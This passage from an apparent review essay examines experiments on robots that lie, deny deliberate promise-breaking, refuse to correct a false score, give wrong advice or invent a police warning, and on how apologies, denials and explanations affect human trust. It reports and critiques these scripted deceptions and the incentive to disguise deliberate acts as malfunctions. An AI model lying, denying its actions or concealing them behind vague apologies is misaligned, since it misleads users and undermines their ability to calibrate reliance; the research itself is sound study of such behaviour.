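| Choice, apology | 6 of 20 (30.0%) | 2.88 | 6.50 |
| Choice, denial | 12 of 20 (60.0%) | about 3.2 | 5.05 |

People retaliated significantly more often after a choice than after a slip (45.0% versus 21.4%), and more often after a denial than after an apology (43.9% versus 22.0%). The 60% rate differed significantly from the rates in both slip versions, but not quite from the rate among people who heard an apology for the choice (p = 0.057). Sebo and colleagues ran six tests to compare every pair of versions. After a strict correction for the number of tests, only the difference between the highest and lowest rates remains significant.

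Celebrating a move and then denying it may provoke people no more than the separate effects of the deliberate choice and the denial added together. Compared with an apology for a slip, the denial raised the retaliation rate by about 14 percentage points and the choice raised it by about 16. Adding both to the lowest rate gives 44%, or about nine people out of 20. Twelve people retaliated, but a difference of three could easily be chance.

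Not everyone who immobilised Echo was taking revenge. When Sebo and colleagues asked what had influenced people's choices, most mentioned strategy, whatever they had chosen. Many of those who immobilised Echo at the first opportunity did mention retaliation, and one wrote, "I wanted to get Echo back for lying to me." But by shouting "Yes!" after the move and then winning the round, Echo had also shown people that the move was useful. That could explain part of the effect of Echo's choice, though not of its denial.

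If participants were angry, their anger passed quickly. Over all three power-ups, people who had seen a deliberate breach immobilised Echo 27.5% of the time, and people who had seen a slip did so 21.4% of the time. Without the first power-up, the rates were about 19% and 21%, so the difference had disappeared by the later rounds. Fifty of the 82 participants never immobilised Echo, and only 11 did so every time.

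Some participants made a promise in return, saying things like "ok, I won't immobilize you either." On the questionnaire, 20 participants agreed that they had promised this, and 18 of them never immobilised Echo, even though it had broken its own promise. About half of the other 62 never did either. Those who said they had promised also trusted Echo more, and Sebo and colleagues suggest that these participants may simply be trusting people. But participants answered the questionnaire after the game, so those who had immobilised Echo had a reason not to remember promising that they wouldn't.

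### The honest apology that seemed most like a lie

People agreed most strongly that Echo had lied when it apologised for its choice, although this was the only version in which it described the events accurately. They agreed significantly less when the robot broke its promise on purpose and then denied it (5.05 against 6.50, p = 0.002).

This is probably because people were thinking of the promise. An apology that includes "I promised I wouldn't, and I did" reminds them of it and confirms that Echo broke it. A denial may leave some people wondering whether the game malfunctioned, much as rock-paper-scissors players took Nico's false announcements for errors. If so, people's ratings of whether a robot lied are a poor measure of whether it did, and a designer who tried to minimise those ratings could end up with a robot that never confesses.

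Sebo and colleagues had worried that the denials would count as a second offence, because each seemed to contradict what Echo had just said. They conclude that the ratings don't support this, since denial did not raise the ratings overall. But the ratings came from a single question about lying, so they can't show whether people saw one lie or two, and the broken promise had already pushed most answers towards the top of the scale.

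The robot that apologised for a slip suffered the least retaliation and received the highest trust rating, which was significantly higher than that of the robot that apologised for its choice (p = 0.042). Echo therefore seems to have benefited from its false excuse about the button but not from its false denial. Later work also indicates that people forgive errors more readily than choices. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) found that a partner who explained a breach of trust as an error recovered on every measured aspect of trustworthiness. A partner who explained it as a choice recovered only in perceived ability, not in benevolence or integrity. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

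This gives a robot's designers an incentive to pass off deliberate behaviour as a malfunction. Sebo and colleagues warn that doing so may mislead people about a robot's real capabilities and intentions. Someone who believes the robot pressed the wrong button will expect it to be clumsy, and will be unprepared for it to break promises when it gains from doing so.

### Why denial can work for people

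The experiment with Echo adapted a 2004 study by the psychologist Peter Kim and colleagues, which Sebo and colleagues summarise. Participants played a hiring manager and watched a video of an interview with an accountant. The accountant was accused of filing a client's taxes incorrectly, either through ignorance of the tax code or on purpose, and either apologised or denied it. Participants trusted the accountant more after an apology if the accusation was of ignorance, but more after a denial if it was of dishonesty.

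The usual explanation is that people weigh evidence about ability and character differently. Nobody thinks less of a great mathematician for one mistake in addition, so admitting a slip does little harm to a reputation. But one case of cheating in an exam outweighs many exams taken honestly. Admitting dishonesty therefore does serious harm, while denying it at least leaves room for doubt.

The results for Echo only partly agree with this. On the trust scale, the effect of a denial depended on the type of breach (p = 0.035), in the same direction as in the accountant study. After a slip, people trusted the robot significantly more if it apologised. After a choice, they trusted it slightly more if it denied the act, but that difference was not significant. In round 4, however, they retaliated twice as often after a denial of the choice as after an apology for it.

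Sebo and colleagues suggest that retaliation was an immediate, visceral response, while answering the questionnaire required reflection. People also answered it six rounds later, after Echo had shown good will and many of the angriest people had already retaliated.

The difference in evidence seems more important. The hiring managers heard an accusation about the past and couldn't know whether it was true. Echo's opponents saw their own ships stop moving, and half of them heard Echo cheer, so its denial couldn't earn the benefit of the doubt. Kim and colleagues also found that when a denial of dishonesty was later shown to be a lie, the person was trusted less than if they had apologized. The retaliation against Echo fits that finding well, because its opponents knew from the start that the denial was a lie, or at least had good reason to think so.

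People may also hold a broken promise against a robot less than against a human, in which case denying it would help the robot less. Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (2022), had 44 people lend real money, up to $13 a round, to a human or a Nao robot that collected boxes in a virtual maze. In two of the rounds, some partners returned less than they had promised, for no visible reason. Others returned the same reduced amount because they had played badly or had collected boxes that only they could profit from. Ratings of the partner's integrity fell by similar amounts in all three cases, and afterwards people lent more to the robot than to the human.

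Alarcon and colleagues suggest that people may not think a robot is capable of betrayal. The evidence is weak because the study split 44 people across six conditions, about seven in each. The robot also sat beside the lender while the human partner was in another room, so its physical presence may have mattered as much as its being a machine.

### Denials that people cannot check

Denial worked better in an online experiment where people could not tell what had gone wrong. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), participants sent medicine to simulated hospital rooms, either letting a robot deliver it alone or steering the robot themselves. The robot failed a quarter of the time when it worked alone. After a failure, it gave a short explanation, a long one, an apology with a promise, or a denial such as "I didn't make a mistake.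 No one was there to get the delivery."

From people's choices, the researchers estimated whether each person's trust was high or low and how likely it was to change after each message:

| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

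Denial kept trust better than the other messages did, but it was among the worst at regaining trust once lost. That makes sense if a denial works by shifting the blame, because only someone who still trusts the robot will accept its version. But the estimates come from only 16 people making 60 deliveries each. Even if they had always let the robot work alone, it would have failed only about 240 times, split among four messages, so the small gap between denial and a short explanation may be due to chance. Each delivery also introduced a robot with a new name, so nobody had to deal again with one that had made a doubtful denial.

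High trust lowered participants' expected scores. Steering the robot by hand always earned 30 points. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 and a failed one lost 100, so a robot that succeeded three times in four earned an average of 12.5. A message that persuaded people to keep relying on the robot therefore put them at a disadvantage. Mangalindan and colleagues advise designers to use denial only when it is true. The scoring shows one reason for this advice, since a false denial can keep people relying on a machine they would do better to stop using.

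Denial looks less attractive when people meet the robot in person. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, 2025), a laboratory study, compared apology, denial and compensation after two kinds of breach. According to a thesis with the same title (Melot Chesnel, 2024), a Pepper robot either played badly in a collaborative game or cheated. Denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did, after both cheating and bad play. If denial had the same advantage for robots that it had for the accountant, it should have shown up after the cheating. However, a person can find a denial unpleasant and still partly believe it, so discomfort does not necessarily mean distrust.

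A robot that breaks a rule on purpose can also try to justify itself by saying which values its action served. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with a total of 3,596 people, in which justifications reduced disapproval and restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness better than mere explanations did. A justification requires a respectable reason, such as keeping a more important rule, and Echo had none because it broke its promise to gain an advantage in a game.

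### When the robot does it again

Echo broke its promise once and then behaved well, which is the easiest case for repairing trust. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan studied a harder case, in which a robot working with 240 people made three mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. According to the World Economic Forum (2023), none of these fully restored trust after the third mistake. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that people's views of the robot's ability and integrity never fully recovered.

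*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* also reports that people thought a human-like robot had less integrity than a machine-like one when it apologised, denied a mistake or made a promise. A small humanoid such as Echo may therefore be a poor choice for delivering a denial or an apology.

A promise to do better is particularly risky if the robot fails again. In the online study *Robot Broken Promise?*, a robot's words and gestures repeatedly failed to match. People trusted it significantly less when it promised to improve and then failed again than when it only apologised. Both of Echo's apologies included such a promise, and the researchers made sure Echo kept it. If Echo had immobilised people again in round 8, those who had heard the apology might have trusted it least.

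In the puzzle experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, people's ratings of the robot fell less when it failed in the same way three times than when it failed in three different ways, perhaps because they learned what to expect. That probably doesn't extend to broken promises. People can work around a gripper that they know tends to slip, but once they know that a robot tends to break its word, they can't rely on its next promise.

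Even the best attempts to repair trust achieve little on average. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a 2025 meta-analysis in which Esterwood and Robert combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect compared with no repair was so small that Esterwood calls it "not practically meaningful". The meta-analysis covered only studies that included a robot that didn't attempt repair. The experiment with Echo had no such version, so it can't show whether the apologies calmed people down or the denials provoked them.

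## False counts and wrong advice that served no one

Breaking its promise helped Echo win a round, but robots in two other experiments gained nothing from their false statements. One, called Robovie, told people they had found too few objects to win a prize, and the other gave players wrong advice in a memory game. Neither had an obvious reason to lie, so people found it hard to tell whether they had heard a lie or an error.

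### How Robovie refused people a prize

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 40 undergraduates each spend 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. A hidden operator controlled its speech and movement, following a script the team published in *Coding Manual for the Study* (2013). Before judging the participant's performance, Robovie introduced itself, talked about bonsai trees and complimented the participant's shoes. The participant also watched it disagree with an experimenter about where the trees came from, and the experimenter eventually admitted that Robovie was right.

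Participants then played a scavenger hunt for a $20 prize. Each picked a card listing 20 items and had two minutes to find at least seven, calling them out and crossing them off while Robovie kept count. The researchers made the game easy enough for everyone to succeed, but Robovie always said the total was five. One man had found 11, according to Science Space & Robots' *Participants Argue With Robot, Accuse It of Lying, in Experiment* (2012).

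The experimenter had left the room, so participants could argue only with Robovie. If they said they had found enough items, it replied, "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that." If they showed it their crossed-off list, it said they must be mistaken. If they asked which items it had counted, it said it had kept track only of the number. If they asked for the experimenter, it said there was no need because the decision was its responsibility.

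After giving the false count, Robovie also lied about its record and blamed participants for a discrepancy it had created, much like the robot that denied its mistake. A participant who lost their temper could have been reacting to the count, the blame or Robovie's stubbornness.

Heather Gary, a doctoral student on the team, says in Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* that most participants argued with Robovie and some accused it of lying or cheating. The researchers counted a remark as an accusation only if it implied that Robovie was misleading the participant on purpose, as in "You're lying!" or "I think you rigged the test." They treated "I got eleven" as an ordinary objection and did not count even "You're one stubborn robot!" as an accusation.

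The distinction is useful because a person can dispute a statement without doubting the speaker's honesty. But someone who shouts "You're lying!" at a robot in an argument may mean only that it is wrong, and may not defend the accusation afterwards.

### How much people blamed Robovie

Each participant then had a 50-minute interview. The interviewer asked whether Robovie was a living being, a technology or something in between, and whether it could think, have feelings, be trusted, be a friend or be forgiven. The interviewer also asked about free will and whether Robovie should be allowed to vote. For comparison, the interviewer asked about a human who had caused the same harm and a vending machine that had failed to give the right change. Participants rated how responsible and how accountable each of the three would be, from 1 to 7. The interviewer revealed the hidden operator only after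 these ratings.

Kahn and colleagues report that 26 of 40 participants (65%) held Robovie morally accountable at least somewhat. On average, participants held it less accountable than the human but more accountable than the vending machine. With a sample this small, the true share among similar students could plausibly be from about 50% to 78%. The 65% also includes both people who blamed Robovie slightly and people who blamed it heavily.

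People who believed that Robovie had a mind did not always blame it. In *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*, Ackerman reports that about three-quarters of participants thought Robovie could think, could be their friend and could be forgiven. Half considered it conscious, but only about 30% thought it had emotions.

The script may have led participants to blame Robovie more. One of Robovie's prepared replies was "I am responsible for making this judgment," and the interviewer later asked how responsible Robovie was. Some participants may have accepted the robot's own description of its role. A version in which Robovie gave the same false count without claiming responsibility would show how much the claim mattered.

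The comparisons are also uneven. Participants believed Robovie had just cost them $20 and had argued with it face to face, but they only imagined the human and the vending machine. Wrong change is also usually a smaller loss than $20. Some of the extra blame for Robovie could therefore reflect the larger loss and fresh annoyance, not just a belief that a humanoid robot is more accountable than a simpler machine.

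In the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), the researchers argue that the laws of armed conflict should consider the moral accountability of robots. The experiment gives a reason to study how people would assign blame in war, but a scavenger hunt is weak evidence of how they would assign it after a robot had killed someone.

### Blame for a lie and blame for an error

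In the study, 65% of participants held Robovie at least somewhat accountable for scoring the hunt wrongly. Kahn and colleagues write that the robot "incorrectly assessed" people's performance, and the university's release also refers to wrongly scoring the hunt. Live Science reports the same result as 65% holding Robovie at least somewhat accountable "for lying", but the figure does not show that all of these participants thought it had lied, and many may not have.

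In the interviews, one participant said, "He's accountable because that's his job." That reason applies equally to an incompetent scorekeeper and a dishonest one. Another thought that a malfunctioning machine would not be responsible, because it couldn't fix itself, but would still be accountable for failing to do what it was for. Asked about forgiveness, a third said that a robot would have no "ulterior motive" for making them angry.

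The researchers' wording probably also explains why the experiment is missing from Esposito and colleagues' review of deceptive robots, although Robovie's count was as deliberate as Nico's false announcements.

When Robovie tried to shake hands at the start of the experiment, its arm failed to rise properly for 34% of participants. Those people had seen an unplanned malfunction minutes before they heard the false count. If a visible fault makes an innocent error more believable, they should have been less likely than the others to accuse Robovie of lying.

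The researchers had coded both the handshakes and the accusations, so they could have compared the two groups. But the smaller group had only about 14 people, so the comparison would have revealed only a very large difference. A better test would make the arm fail for a random half of a larger sample.

### Wrong suggestions in a memory game

Alessandra Rossi and Silvia Rossi (2023) tested false advice in a game of Memory, in which a player turns over face-down cards to find matching pairs. The robot's role was to help the player. Rossi, Esposito and colleagues (2023) explain in *ERROR* that it tracked which cards the player had turned over, how often and when. It then suggested a card's column or exact position using Q-learning, a method in which a program learns from rewards which actions work best.

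The 37 participants were between 18 and 59 years old, and most had little or no experience with robots. Twenty played with an honest robot, and the other 17 played with one that gave wrong suggestions 20% of the time. The researchers kept the share low because people would never have trusted a robot that was always wrong, and so could not have lost trust in it.

Rossi and colleagues define a lie much as Wagner does, and they add that their robot did not take advantage of its lies. A suggestion such as "try the second column" implies that the card there will help, although the suggestion itself is not strictly true or false. If the robot's program identified a better card but recommended a worse one, the advice fits the definition reasonably well.

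Players with the deceptive robot rated it as less reliable (p = 0.011) and had less faith that it would succeed in situations where it was untested (p = 0.046). The test results imply large differences, of about 0.9 and 0.7 standard deviations, but the result for faith would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for running two tests.

The researchers also measured trust by whether players accepted the robot's suggestions to choose a card. Players accepted suggestions less often when more of them were wrong, with a correlation of −0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1. Esposito and colleagues describe this as players being less willing to accept future suggestions, but the shorter account in *ERROR* does not specify whether the researchers counted only later ones.

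If the count included the wrong suggestions, acceptance could fall without any loss of trust. Suppose a player hears 20 suggestions, four of them wrong. The player remembers those four cards, ignores the bad advice and follows the other 16 suggestions, for an acceptance rate of 80%. Someone who follows every suggestion from the honest robot has a rate of 100%, but may not trust good advice any more than the first player does.

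The causation could also partly run the other way. A player who ignores good advice will probably need more turns to find all the pairs, which gives the robot more opportunities to make wrong suggestions. To avoid both problems, the researchers could compare how often players followed correct suggestions before and after they first discovered a wrong one.

### When people cannot tell a lie from a fault

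Players in the memory game could discover that a suggestion was wrong by turning over the card, and participants in the scavenger hunt could check Robovie's total against their own list. Neither check showed why the robot had said something false. Rossi and colleagues report that some players did not realise that the robot meant to deceive them, which is understandable because a robot that is right four times in five seems useful but faulty.

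Players could have rated the robot less reliable without suspecting it of lying, because a robot that gives bad advice a fifth of the time is less reliable whatever the cause. Comparing it with a robot that made the same number of honest errors would not show whether suspicion mattered, since players would hear exactly the same advice from both. The researchers would have to vary what they told players, for example by telling one group that the robot had a software fault and another that it sometimes misled players on purpose.

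An experiment at a fantasy festival in Barcelona supports the idea that errors alone can lower these ratings. In *Evaluating the Effect of Theory of Mind on People's Trust*, Rossi, Andriella and colleagues had 123 people play a guessing game about the publication dates of science fiction books with a robot called TIAGo, which a hidden experimenter controlled. TIAGo first guessed a date itself, rightly or wrongly depending on the condition. People who had seen it get the date wrong later rated its reliability about 1.5 points lower on a seven-point scale.

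At the end, each participant chose between two dates for another book. As the researchers had planned, TIAGo then said it believed the answer was wrong, whichever date the person had picked, and offered the chance to change it. This was bad advice for anyone who had been right. In total, 75.6% of participants changed their answer, including some who had first chosen the correct date.

When the researchers asked participants whether the robot had lied to them, 27% said yes, 46.5% said no and 26.5% were unsure. These answers did not depend significantly on whether TIAGo had made the earlier mistake. The mistake therefore made the robot seem less reliable without clearly making it seem more dishonest. The lower ratings in the memory game could likewise be a response to bad advice, even if players never considered that the robot might be lying.

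The Barcelona result also shows that people may follow a robot's advice when they know little themselves. Few people remember when a particular novel came out, but a player in the memory game may have just seen the suggested card. Designers therefore cannot use a fall in accepted advice in one game to predict how much a lie would reduce reliance in another.

### What a believable motive would change

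When a lie and an error would produce the same words, people have to judge which was more likely beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a participant thinks a robot scorekeeper has a 5% chance of miscounting badly and a 1% chance of lying about the total. If the robot would announce "five" in either case, a participant who hears this false count should consider an error five times as likely as a lie. If the robot could keep the $20 for its own team, the participant might raise the chance of a lie to 10%, which would make a lie twice as likely as an error.

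Robovie's refusal to reconsider is weaker evidence of lying than a person's would be. An honest human scorekeeper who saw a list with 11 items crossed off would probably agree to check, so a refusal would look suspicious. But a faulty program with the wrong total in memory might repeat it indefinitely. Some participants may also have suspected the researchers, who had a more believable reason to withhold a prize than the robot did.

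In *Scammed by robots*, Erel describes a gambling game that people played with two simple robots, a "Dealer" that shuffled the cards and an "Advisor" that gave recommendations. The researchers tested whether people would see a false recommendation from the Advisor as deliberate collusion between the two robots. The second robot makes a motive easier to imagine, because a player can suspect that the bad advice helps someone.

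Neither Robovie nor the robot in the memory game gave people a comparable reason for suspicion. The two experiments therefore cannot show how people blame or rely on a robot they believe lied for its own gain. They also cannot show whether people make special allowances for machines, because people might also assume that a human with nothing to gain was mistaken. The Robovie experiment measured blame but did not later give people a chance to follow or reject the robot's advice. Players in the memory game had that choice, but the researchers did not report whom the players blamed.

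One experiment could measure both by changing the rules of the memory game. Half of the players would learn that the robot earned a point whenever they missed a pair, and the other half that it earned nothing. A practice round with good advice would show whether the players who knew about the points were more cautious before the robot misled anyone. Both groups would then receive the same wrong suggestions at the same points in the game, followed by advice that was always correct, which they could accept or reject. If acceptance fell further among the players who knew about the points, bad advice alone could not explain the difference.

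## A robot driving assistant that invented a police warning

In *Lying About Lying*, Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023) tested a driving assistant that falsely claimed to have detected police ahead. Unlike Robovie and the robot in the memory game, it explained to some people afterwards that it had lied to make them slow down. Whatever the assistant said, people trusted it less after the drive, but they lost the least trust when it said "I am sorry" without admitting that it had lied.

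### A drive to the hospital

In the experiment, 341 people played a simple driving game online and 20 played it in person. Georgia Tech's 2023 news release about the study quotes the messages that players saw. Players first answered a questionnaire about their trust in the robot, then read that they were rushing a friend to hospital and that the friend would die if they took too long.

As they started the engine, the assistant beeped and said, "My sensors detect police up ahead." It advised them to stay under the 20 mph speed limit and said the journey would otherwise take significantly longer. The game then recorded their speed.

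When the players arrived, they read in another text that there had been no police on the way and that they were now asking the assistant why it had given them false information. The assistant gave one of five replies, assigned at random, and the players filled in the trust questionnaire again.

The players therefore did not discover the falsehood themselves. On a real road, a driver who saw no police would have little reason to think the warning was false, since a patrol car could have driven away. The text also used the phrase "false information", which could describe a sensor error as well as a lie.

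### How many drivers obeyed

With the assistant, 45% of in-person players and 31% of online players kept to the speed limit, compared with 11% of online players who drove without it.

Esposito and colleagues describe these results confusingly. They write that 45% "complied with speeding requests", although the assistant asked people not to speed, and that only 11% "exceeded speed limits" without it. If the second statement were right, 89% of people would have driven slowly without a warning and only 31% with one, so a police warning would have made most people speed.

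The news release reports the opposite, that people were 3.5 times more likely not to speed when the assistant advised them. That figure fits an odds ratio. The odds of keeping to the limit were 31 to 69 (about 0.45) with the assistant and 11 to 89 (about 0.12) without it, a ratio of about 3.6. The percentage of people who kept to the limit was 2.8 times as high with the assistant, at 31% compared with 11%.

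About 11 in 100 people would probably have kept to the speed limit without the warning, so it changed the behaviour of roughly 20 in 100 online players. That effect is large for a short message, and too large to attribute to chance. Even so, more than two-thirds of the online players who got the warning sped.

The higher in-person figure of 45% is much less certain because it represents only nine of 20 people. The true share among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 66%, a range that includes the online result. Esposito and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect different levels of trust or perceived authority, but it could easily be chance. The in-person participants were also younger, averaging 19 years old compared with 36 online, and were mostly women, while the online players were mostly men. The comparison group without the assistant played online, so the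 in-person group has no equivalent baseline.

Those who obeyed in person often said that the assistant knew more about the situation than they did. This is a sensible reason to believe a machine that claims to have sensors, and it made the lie hard to resist, since the players could not check what was up ahead.

The warning also gave them a reason to slow down even if they cared only about arriving quickly. In an invented example, the hospital is two miles away, so the drive takes six minutes at the 20 mph limit and three at 40 mph. If a police stop takes ten minutes, a speeding driver with probability *p* of being stopped needs 3 + 10*p* minutes on average, which is longer than driving at the limit whenever *p* is above 0.3. A driver who believes the warning could therefore slow down for the friend's sake, but with no police on the road, the friend would arrive three minutes later than by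 speeding.

The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the lie about police, because the message also included advice, a reminder of the speed limit and a prediction about the length of the journey. An assistant that gave the advice without mentioning police might have slowed some of the same people. Comparing the two versions would show how much the false claim added.

### Five replies and their effect on trust

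| Reply | What the assistant said | Apologised | Admitted the lie | Trust after the drive (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No apology | "You have arrived at your destination." | No | No | Fell |
| Basic apology without admission | "I am sorry." | Yes | No | Fell least |
| Basic apology with admission | "I am sorry that I deceived you." | Yes | Yes | Fell |
| Emotional apology | "I am very sorry from the bottom of my heart," followed by "Please forgive me for deceiving you." | Yes | Yes | Fell |
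| Explanation | "I am sorry. I thought you would drive recklessly" because of "an unstable emotional state", so "deceiving you had the best chance of convincing you to slow down." | Yes | Yes | Fell least among the three replies that admitted the lie |

None of the replies restored trust to its level before the drive. Online, the type of reply made a significant difference, and the basic apology without admission differed from the other four. The laboratory experiment had 20 people, or about four per reply, so it had little chance of detecting any difference between replies.

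Accounts of the study differ on whether this apology did best or worst. Esposito and colleagues write that it "resulted in a significantly lower trust level" than the other replies. The news release says it outperformed them and quotes Webber explaining why it repaired trust best. Webber helped run the experiment, so the release is the more reliable source on this point.

The confusion may come from the word "lower". The researchers compared changes in trust, and a lower change can mean a smaller loss. In an invented example, trust falls from 70 to 64 after one reply and from 70 to 55 after another. The first reply has the lower change but leaves trust higher. Esposito and colleagues describe the "trust change" in their results table as significantly lower for this apology, which could be correct in that sense. The sentence about a lower trust level would then be a misreading of the same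 result.

Neither account gives the average loss for each reply, so it is unclear whether the short apology's advantage was large enough to matter outside an experiment. The best-supported finding is the ranking of the replies.

The emotional apology raises another problem with the review's summary. Esposito and colleagues treat it as a second lie, in which the assistant feigns feelings for its own benefit. They give such lies an up arrow for trust in their grid and cite this study as part of the evidence. But they also report that trust fell after every reply, so the arrow can mean at most that a reply limited the loss of trust, and another reply limited it more than the emotional apology did.

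### What people believe when the assistant does not admit lying

Webber explains the result by saying that "People don't yet have an understanding that robots are capable of deception." On this account, "I am sorry" preserves trust because people who hear it wrongly assume that a sensor failed. People who hear "I deceived you" learn that the robot misled them, which is worse than a malfunction.

The reactions to Nico and the ShakeTime! referee make this plausible. The driving assistant had also mentioned its sensors, so people had an obvious part to blame.

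But leaving room for an innocent explanation was not enough, because the assistant that gave no apology didn't admit lying either, and it did worse than the one that said "I am sorry". It answered a question about false information with "You have arrived at your destination", which may have seemed evasive or suggested that it could not understand the question. The assistant that apologized at least acknowledged that something had gone wrong, and doing so also helped the robot arm in the puzzle experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues.

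In the experiment, adding "that I deceived you" to an apology made it less effective. No version admitted the lie without apologising, such as "I deceived you," so the results can't show whether an apology helps once people know about a lie.

The wording of the admission may also have mattered. All three confessions used a form of "deceived," which is a harsh word. An assistant could admit the same thing by saying, "There were no police. I said there were because I wanted you to slow down." People might have forgiven this version more easily if they disliked the harsh word more than the deception itself.

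Researchers could test Webber's explanation directly by asking people, before the assistant replies, whether they think the false warning was a fault or a lie. If the short apology works by letting people keep believing it was a fault, it should have little advantage among those who already suspect a lie.

People who mistake a lie for a fault can be unprepared for the next lie, as with Echo's excuse about the wrong button. A driver who blames a sensor for the false police warning has no particular reason to doubt other alarming messages that would make people slow down, such as one about the brakes. The short apology may preserve trust but make drivers worse at judging when to rely on the assistant.

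Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that deliberate breaches of trust did more damage to moral trust, while failures of competence affected trust in performance. Rogers and colleagues used the Trust Perception Scale-HRI, on which people rate how often they expect a robot to do things such as function successfully or make errors. A single score from such a scale can hide the distinction between moral trust and trust in performance, as the combined trust measure in ShakeTime! did.

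### A short apology against a full one

The result is surprising given research on apologies between people. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of apologies by AI systems, lists 12 components linked to effective apologies in research on humans. They include a cue such as "sorry", taking responsibility, an explanation, regret, a promise to reform, an offer of repair and a request for forgiveness.

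"I am sorry" contains little besides the cue. The basic apology with an admission adds responsibility. The emotional apology adds regret and a request for forgiveness, while the explanation adds a reason. "I am sorry" had the fewest components and did best, so the number of components is a poor predictor of how people will respond to a robot that has lied.

None of the replies included a promise that the assistant would stop lying or an offer to make up for the lie. A promise to be honest might be the most useful part of an apology to someone who has just learned that a machine misled them, although it would do little good if they no longer believed the machine.

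Research on ordinary robot failures also supports fuller replies. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe an apology with an explanation as one of the most effective ways to repair trust, and cite work by LeMasurier and colleagues in which detailed explanations did better than generic acknowledgements. An explanation of a failure usually gives an innocent cause, such as a dropped part or a blocked camera, but a truthful explanation of a lie has to reveal that there was no innocent cause. This may be why confessions with an explanation did better than those without one, but the explanation did not make up for the harm done by confessing.

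The short apology also doesn't give drivers information that would help them work out what went wrong and adjust their trust, which Harland and colleagues consider one purpose of an apology. They warn that people who trust a system too much may rely on it in ways that put them at risk. By that standard, the apology that preserves the most trust isn't necessarily the best one, and ranking replies this way rewards the assistant for keeping drivers uninformed.

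The assistant didn't have to say anything false to get this advantage. Saying "I am sorry" conceals the truth without falsifying it, whereas Echo's excuse was a second lie. A company that wanted to protect its product's reputation could use such an apology while telling itself that the product had not lied again.

### Who stood to gain from the warning

Esposito and colleagues classify the police warning as neither beneficial nor harmful to the robot or the driver. Rogers's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You*, presents this line of research as a study of robots that lie to benefit others. The two descriptions are compatible because Esposito and colleagues are classifying one lie, while Rogers is describing the line of research.

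In the story, the version of the assistant that explained itself said it expected the driver to be reckless and wanted to prevent that. By that account, the warning was an other-oriented lie, because a slower drive would protect the driver, the passenger and anyone else on the road. The assistant gained nothing for itself, unless meeting a safe-driving goal that its designers might have given it counts as a gain.

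The other four replies gave no motive. Someone who heard "I am sorry that I deceived you" had to guess why the robot had lied, and the likely guesses were unflattering to it, since the lie seemed to delay a dying friend for no reason. That could be why the explanation did best among the confessions, even though it told drivers that they were emotionally unstable. This is a kind of accusation, and people in the Pepper experiment had reacted badly to accusations.

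The researchers used the lie to see how people would respond, and it served no one in the game. It saved nobody from a crash, and there was no friend to delay. This seems to be what Esposito and colleagues mean by calling the lie neutral.

Even within the story, the lie may not have been beneficial, despite its good motive. The driver and the friend had different interests, because the friend needed to arrive quickly as well as safely. The assistant settled that trade-off by giving the driver false information about the road. It also claimed that speeding would take longer, using the driver's wish to arrive quickly to get the driver to arrive later.

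ARCS Foundation's *Humans Lie, But Should Artificial Intelligence Too?* (2024), an article about Rogers's research, introduces well-meant lies with examples such as pretending to like a gift. A polite lie about a gift rarely leads to an urgent decision, but the police warning was useful only if the driver acted on it.

An honest assistant could have pursued the same goal by saying that a crash would take up far more time than speeding would save. The experiment did not test this message, but if the message had slowed as many people as the invented police did, the lie would have been unnecessary even by the assistant's own reasoning.

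### What a simulated emergency can show

The paper's title calls the scenario "high-stakes", which fits the story better than the participants' situation, since nobody could die, crash or get a speeding ticket. People may drive fast in a computer game because it is fun, and they may obey a message on the screen because they think the researchers want them to. The 89% who sped without the assistant may have been worried about the friend, but the number alone doesn't prove it.

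The game is better evidence of differences between groups than of how many real drivers would obey. Players with and without the assistant faced the same imaginary danger, so a gap of 20 percentage points suggests that the warning influenced players. The share who obeyed a similar warning might not be 31% among drivers with an injured friend in the back seat, because real fear could make them more willing to follow a confident machine, or make them ignore everything except the road.

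The timing of the apology is a further limitation. People rated their trust immediately after the reply and did not drive again. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016), a robot guide made a mistake in a simulated office evacuation and then tried to regain people's trust with an apology, a promise or extra reasons to follow it. These worked when the robot offered them as it next asked people to trust it, but not straight after the mistake. The five replies might therefore rank differently if the assistant apologised while giving its next police warning.

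Trust reported on a questionnaire may also be a poor guide to what people do when they think the danger is real. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Howard, Wagner and others filled part of a real building with artificial smoke and set off an alarm while participants were inside. All 26 participants followed a robot guide, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The same researchers had found in on-screen simulations that a single mistake greatly reduced trust.

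That robot had made errors but had not lied, and nobody had told its followers that it would deceive them for their own good. Still, the contrast is a reason not to assume that a driver who rates the assistant badly after a false warning will ignore the next one. Rogers and colleagues measured obedience before people knew about the lie and trust afterwards. A second drive, with another warning that might be false, would show whether the loss of trust changed how people drove.

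## Which robot lies people accept

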